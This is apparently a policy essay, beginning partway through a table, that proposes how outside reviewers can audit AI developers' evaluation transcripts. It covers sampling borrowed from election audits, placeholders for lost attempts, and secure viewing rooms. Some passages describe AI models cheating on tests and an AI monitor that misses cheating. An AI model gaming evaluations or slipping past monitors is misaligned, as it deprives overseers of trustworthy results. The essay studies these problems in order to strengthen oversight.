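| 2. Fix the record | Developer, while outside organisations keep dated copies of the hashes | One hour after the last attempt | Someone edits a transcript after learning that a reviewer wants it |
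| 3. Register the evaluation | Developer | Before the first attempt, with the result added a day before publication | The developer repeats the test and reports the best result |
| 4. Receive the request | A named contact at the developer | Two business days to acknowledge it | The developer ignores the request or picks the samples itself |
| 5. Retrieve the samples | Developer | Five business days | The samples arrive too late to affect the release |
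| 6. Review them | Reviewer | 20 business days | The reviewer has time to find only obvious faults |
| 7. Settle redactions | Both, with a neutral arbiter | Five business days | A dispute keeps the findings secret indefinitely |
| 8. Publish the outcome | Reviewer | Three business days | An unwelcome finding disappears |

Steps 4 to 8 take up to 35 business days, or seven weeks. These limits are only suggestions, though the 20 days for the review match what the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most outside tests. Developers often allow much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If the developer finishes its test seven weeks before the planned release, the review can still influence the decision whether to release.

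The first two steps need little new software. Logs from Inspect already hold each attempt with its score and settings, and recording them in a tamper-evident log can make any later changes detectable. The developer should store the intended solutions with the Inspect logs.

To register a test, the developer gives a registry the tasks, the settings, the planned number of attempts and a hash of the model's weights before the first attempt. An AI institute could run the registry. Before publishing a score, the developer adds the result and the number of attempts it started. The developer could still run the test secretly before registering it, but a regulator could refuse to accept a score from an unregistered test as a reason to release a model.

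In step 4, the reviewer can make a random request, for which a protocol such as NoCherry picks the samples, or a targeted request, which must state what looks odd. To keep the number of requests manageable, the right to make them could be limited to regulators, auditors appointed under a law and evaluators that have an agreement with the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. It makes sense for reviewers to use the same priorities when deciding which evaluations to request samples from.

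The Forum also points out that repeating a whole test is expensive and may be impossible without exposing company secrets, while a review of the test's design can't reveal errors in how the test ran. Transcripts let a reviewer see how it ran without repeating it.

In step 7, the developer marks each passage it wants to remove and gives a reason. If the reviewer disagrees, an arbiter whom both sides chose in advance decides. The developer should not be allowed to redact the reviewer's conclusion or the number of samples the developer withheld. The reviewer then publishes the outcome even if the review found no problems. Otherwise readers would hear only about scores that failed review and couldn't tell how often scores pass.

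### Which attempts belong to the population

*AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, explains that a financial auditor can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that includes the omissions, such as later payments. For an AI evaluation, that source could be the record of computing jobs, since every attempt uses a computer even if nobody keeps the transcript.

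Election officials face the same problem in risk-limiting audits, which check a reported result by examining paper ballots by hand. Verified Voting's *Differences Between RLA Methods* (2020) lists a "ballot manifest" among the requirements for every such audit. The manifest records the number of ballot containers and how many ballots each one holds. Officials must also check the total against a separate count, such as the number of signatures in the poll books. An expert interviewed in *Fight to Vote* warns that without control over the number of ballots, nobody would notice if 100,000 were missing from the machine totals.

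In the invented case, the job records show that the developer started 10,050 attempts, 50 more than it has transcripts for. A cautious reviewer might assume that the model succeeded in all 50. Banuelos and Stark show in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* that election auditors only have to assume the worst about the ballots they select and can't find, not about every missing ballot, even if they know that ballots are missing from the manifest.

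The developer therefore adds 50 placeholders to its list before the draw. If the draw selects a placeholder, the reviewer counts it against the developer's claim. A random sample of 300 from the 10,050 entries would contain one or two of them on average.

The job records come from the developer too, so an embedded evaluator should check them, or the reviewer should compare them with a cloud provider's bill.

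### When the first sample is not enough

A risk-limiting election audit has no fixed sample size. Stark (2020) explains in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* that auditors test a set of assumptions, at least one of which would be true if the reported winner had lost. They can stop before a full hand count only if the evidence rejects all of them. The "risk limit" is the largest acceptable chance that the audit leaves a wrong result uncorrected. VotingWorks makes audit software that starts another round of sampling if the ballots examined so far don't meet this limit.

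The reviewer in the invented case starts by assuming that a properly run test would have given a score of 40% or more. The first 300 entries contain 90 successes, 16 failures on machines that lacked a necessary software package, and two placeholders. If the model might have succeeded in all 18 doubtful attempts, its score could be 108 of 300, or 36%. With sampling error, the score on the whole test could be as high as about 42%, so the reviewer can't yet confirm that the model is below the threshold.

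The reviewer asks for 600 more entries. If the proportions stay the same, the total is 324 of 900, which is still 36%, but the upper limit falls to about 39%. The reviewer can now accept that the score is below 40%. Both limits use 97.5% confidence because checking twice gives the reviewer two chances to be wrong. Across both rounds, the reviewer has at most about a 5% chance of clearing a model that should have had the safeguards.

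The developer could settle the question sooner by searching all 7,000 failures for the same error message and rerunning the roughly 540 attempts that should match. If the faults had been harder to search for and the second round had also been inconclusive, the reviewer would need a third round.

Faults in one test can also be a reason to check others. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who finds more errors than expected should reassess the risk and consider changing other tests that relied on the original assessment. The missing software package might have spoiled a coding test that the developer ran on the same machines, so the reviewer should request samples from that test too.

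The developer must agree to all this in advance. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audit Guide* (2024) notes that the law allows auditors to escalate some audits. A reviewer without an equivalent right could find a worrying fault in the first 300 transcripts and have no way to learn how common it was.

### If a selected sample is withheld or lost

A developer that doesn't want to hand over a selected transcript should first offer to show it under stricter conditions. If it still refuses after the five days, the reviewer counts the transcript against the developer's claim, as in NoCherry. In the invented case, the developer claims that the model has little dangerous ability, so a withheld transcript counts as the model succeeding at the task. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, it would count as a failure to refuse. The reviewer should never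 accept a substitute transcript, because the developer could then replace every bad one without penalty.

The reviewer should count a lost transcript in the same way and also ask for a written explanation within five business days. A disk failure that destroyed 50 consecutive attempts would be much less suspicious than 50 scattered deletions, all of successful attempts at the most dangerous tasks. If a table of scores was registered with the log, the reviewer could use it to see which results were lost.

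The two sides should also agree on a limit for missing transcripts, such as 2% of the sample, above which the reviewer declares the score unverified. Two missing transcripts out of 300 would be well below this limit. The published outcome should give separate totals for withheld and lost transcripts, since a company that often withholds them needs different treatment from one with unreliable storage.

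### How many hours a review takes

The work in the invented case would take about 291 hours under these assumptions:

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the test, its settings and its intended solutions | Three people, one day each | 24 |
| Reading the first random sample | 298 transcripts, 20 minutes each | 99 |
| Having a second person reread part of it | 60 transcripts, 20 minutes each | 20 |
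| Checking the second random sample for spoiled attempts | 596 transcripts, 5 minutes each | 50 |
| Checking transcripts that an AI model has flagged | 350 transcripts, 10 minutes each | 58 |
| Settling redactions and writing up | One person, one week | 40 |

Three reviewers could review the sampled transcripts in about 12 working days each. Reading all 10,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take one person 3,333 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

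The estimate depends mostly on the length of the transcripts. If each one in the first sample took an hour to read, the total would rise to about 530 hours. At 50 hours each, like some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, 298 transcripts would take almost 15,000 hours, so an AI model would have to do most of the reading.

### What an AI reader misses

In the hypothetical case, the reviewer also has an AI model search all 10,000 transcripts for cheating. The search runs on the developer's own computers, perhaps inside an enclave. The model flags 350 transcripts. The reviewer makes a targeted request for these, and people confirm cheating in 160.

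Past experience suggests that some cases are missing from the 350. Kapoor and colleagues never measured how many faults GPT-5 had missed, and METR's AI reader at first overlooked the false tool outputs in OpenAI's transcripts.

People should therefore also read a random share of the transcripts that the model passed. The first random sample in the invented case already provides such a share, because the model will have passed nearly all of those 298 transcripts. The readers must record their own verdicts before they see the model's.

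Suppose the readers find six cases of cheating, of which the model had flagged five. One missed case in 298 suggests about 34 in the full 10,000, which raises the best estimate of the total from 160 to 194. The estimate is rough, since the model could have missed as few as one or as many as about 185. Even if the readers had found no missed cases, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the model had missed fewer than about 100. Counting the cheating attempts as failures would lower the score, so they don't weaken the claim that it is below 40%, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how the model behaves.

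The reviewer can measure the model's misses more directly by planting altered transcripts among the real ones. If the model finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and they cover only faults the reviewer has already thought of. People reading a random sample can notice problems nobody told the model to look for. For example, a model searching for cheating might not flag any of the attempts that failed because of the missing software package.

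People miss faults too, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, so a second person rereads 60 transcripts. If the two readers often disagree, they should clarify their criteria and start again.

### Where reviewers should read sensitive samples

Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy divides outside evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can send prompts to the model and receive the developer's assertions about its internal tests. At AL2, they can also train the model on their own data and read a detailed description of the developer's methods. They receive full transcripts of internal tests only at AL3, which also gives them access to the model's inner workings.

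Charnock and colleagues say companies can offer different levels for different kinds of access. If developers instead treated these levels as fixed packages, few reviewers would ever see a transcript. A reviewer who only reads samples doesn't need to use the model, and under the EU's Code, the AI Office is already due five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It would make sense to treat a limited sample as a separate kind of access, with conditions that depend on what the transcripts contain.

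Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, provide a way to compare the dangers. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on discussions with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access would contribute to different security problems. The ratings for evaluation data and results are:

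- high for accidental exposure;
- medium for rebuilding the developer's methods, getting around the model's safeguards and theft of login details;
- low for tampering with the model and for using it to cause harm.

The matrix lists no risk of model theft from this type of access. Hurel and colleagues place it among the least risky types overall, along with sending prompts to the model.

The ratings warrant some caution. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and did not consider access by government regulators, and Google supported the project. The matrix also has no separate row for transcripts, which contain much more detail than a table of results. It puts a model's raw reasoning under a different type of access, with a medium risk of theft through distillation.

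The ratings still suggest that reviewers need different conditions for different samples:

| Sample | Viewing conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcript | An encrypted copy on the reviewer's computers, deleted by an agreed date | The reviewer can search and annotate it freely |
| Hazardous, such as a working cyberattack or instructions for handling a pathogen | A secure room at the developer or an AI institute, open only to vetted specialists | One leaked copy could do serious harm |
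| Personal, such as a test built from customers' conversations | A remote workspace that blocks downloads, after the developer has replaced identifying details | The reviewer rarely needs to know who the customer was |
| Proprietary, such as raw reasoning or details of the developer's agent software | A remote workspace or an enclave, with the full text visible but no way to export it | A competitor could learn from it |

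The secure room should have search software and let reviewers keep notes on site, although Illinois law would allow the developer to restrict note-taking.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the most secure option but warn that governments may resist visits by foreign evaluators for fear of espionage. A national AI institute could avoid this problem by providing the room and the specialist. For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell recommend interfaces that limit what each person can request and keep a permanent log of who looked at what.

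If the developer replaces customers' names in a transcript, the edited version no longer matches the original's hash. The developer should therefore commit to both versions before the draw. A vetted person can then compare a few pairs to check that the developer removed only personal details.

### The trade-secret and security objections

Developers can reasonably object that transcripts reveal their methods. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed transcripts may contain information about agent software and weaknesses in safeguards. Evaluators who work with several companies could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Barring individual reviewers from moving straight from one company's samples to a competitor's would reduce this risk, but it would be a burden in a field with so few qualified people.

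These dangers justify restricting who reads the transcripts and where, but not refusing to show any. In the invented case, the reviewer reads at most 1,250 of the 10,000 transcripts and has no access to the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access they need, which favors samples over broader access. The developer can also protect its agent software by redacting passages about it from the published outcome, after the reviewer has seen the full text. If the developer removed those passages before the review, it could hide the setting that produced a misleading score.

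The security objection is that every additional reader adds a risk of leaks. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A reviewer of transcripts could not leak a model this way, because transcripts don't contain its weights. But someone could easily leave a folder of transcripts showing successful cyberattacks on an unprotected server. The matrix rates accidental exposure as the greatest danger for evaluation data, so careful storage and deletion should do more good than withholding ordinary transcripts from reviewers. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatically expiring passwords, rules for how evaluators store transcripts, an obligation to destroy data, and prompt notice of any breach.

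Such precautions take up the developer's staff time, another common objection. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate outside evaluations and following shared standards to shorten negotiations. A standard procedure for samples would also save time, because the developer could prepare the storage, viewing rooms and contracts once and reuse them for every request.

The contracts should not be so strict that they silence reviewers. Tlaie and Farrell support confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, but not if they weaken protections for whistleblowers. A reviewer who finds evidence of a serious danger in a transcript should be free to report it to a regulator without waiting for the developer's consent or for any dispute over redactions to be settled.
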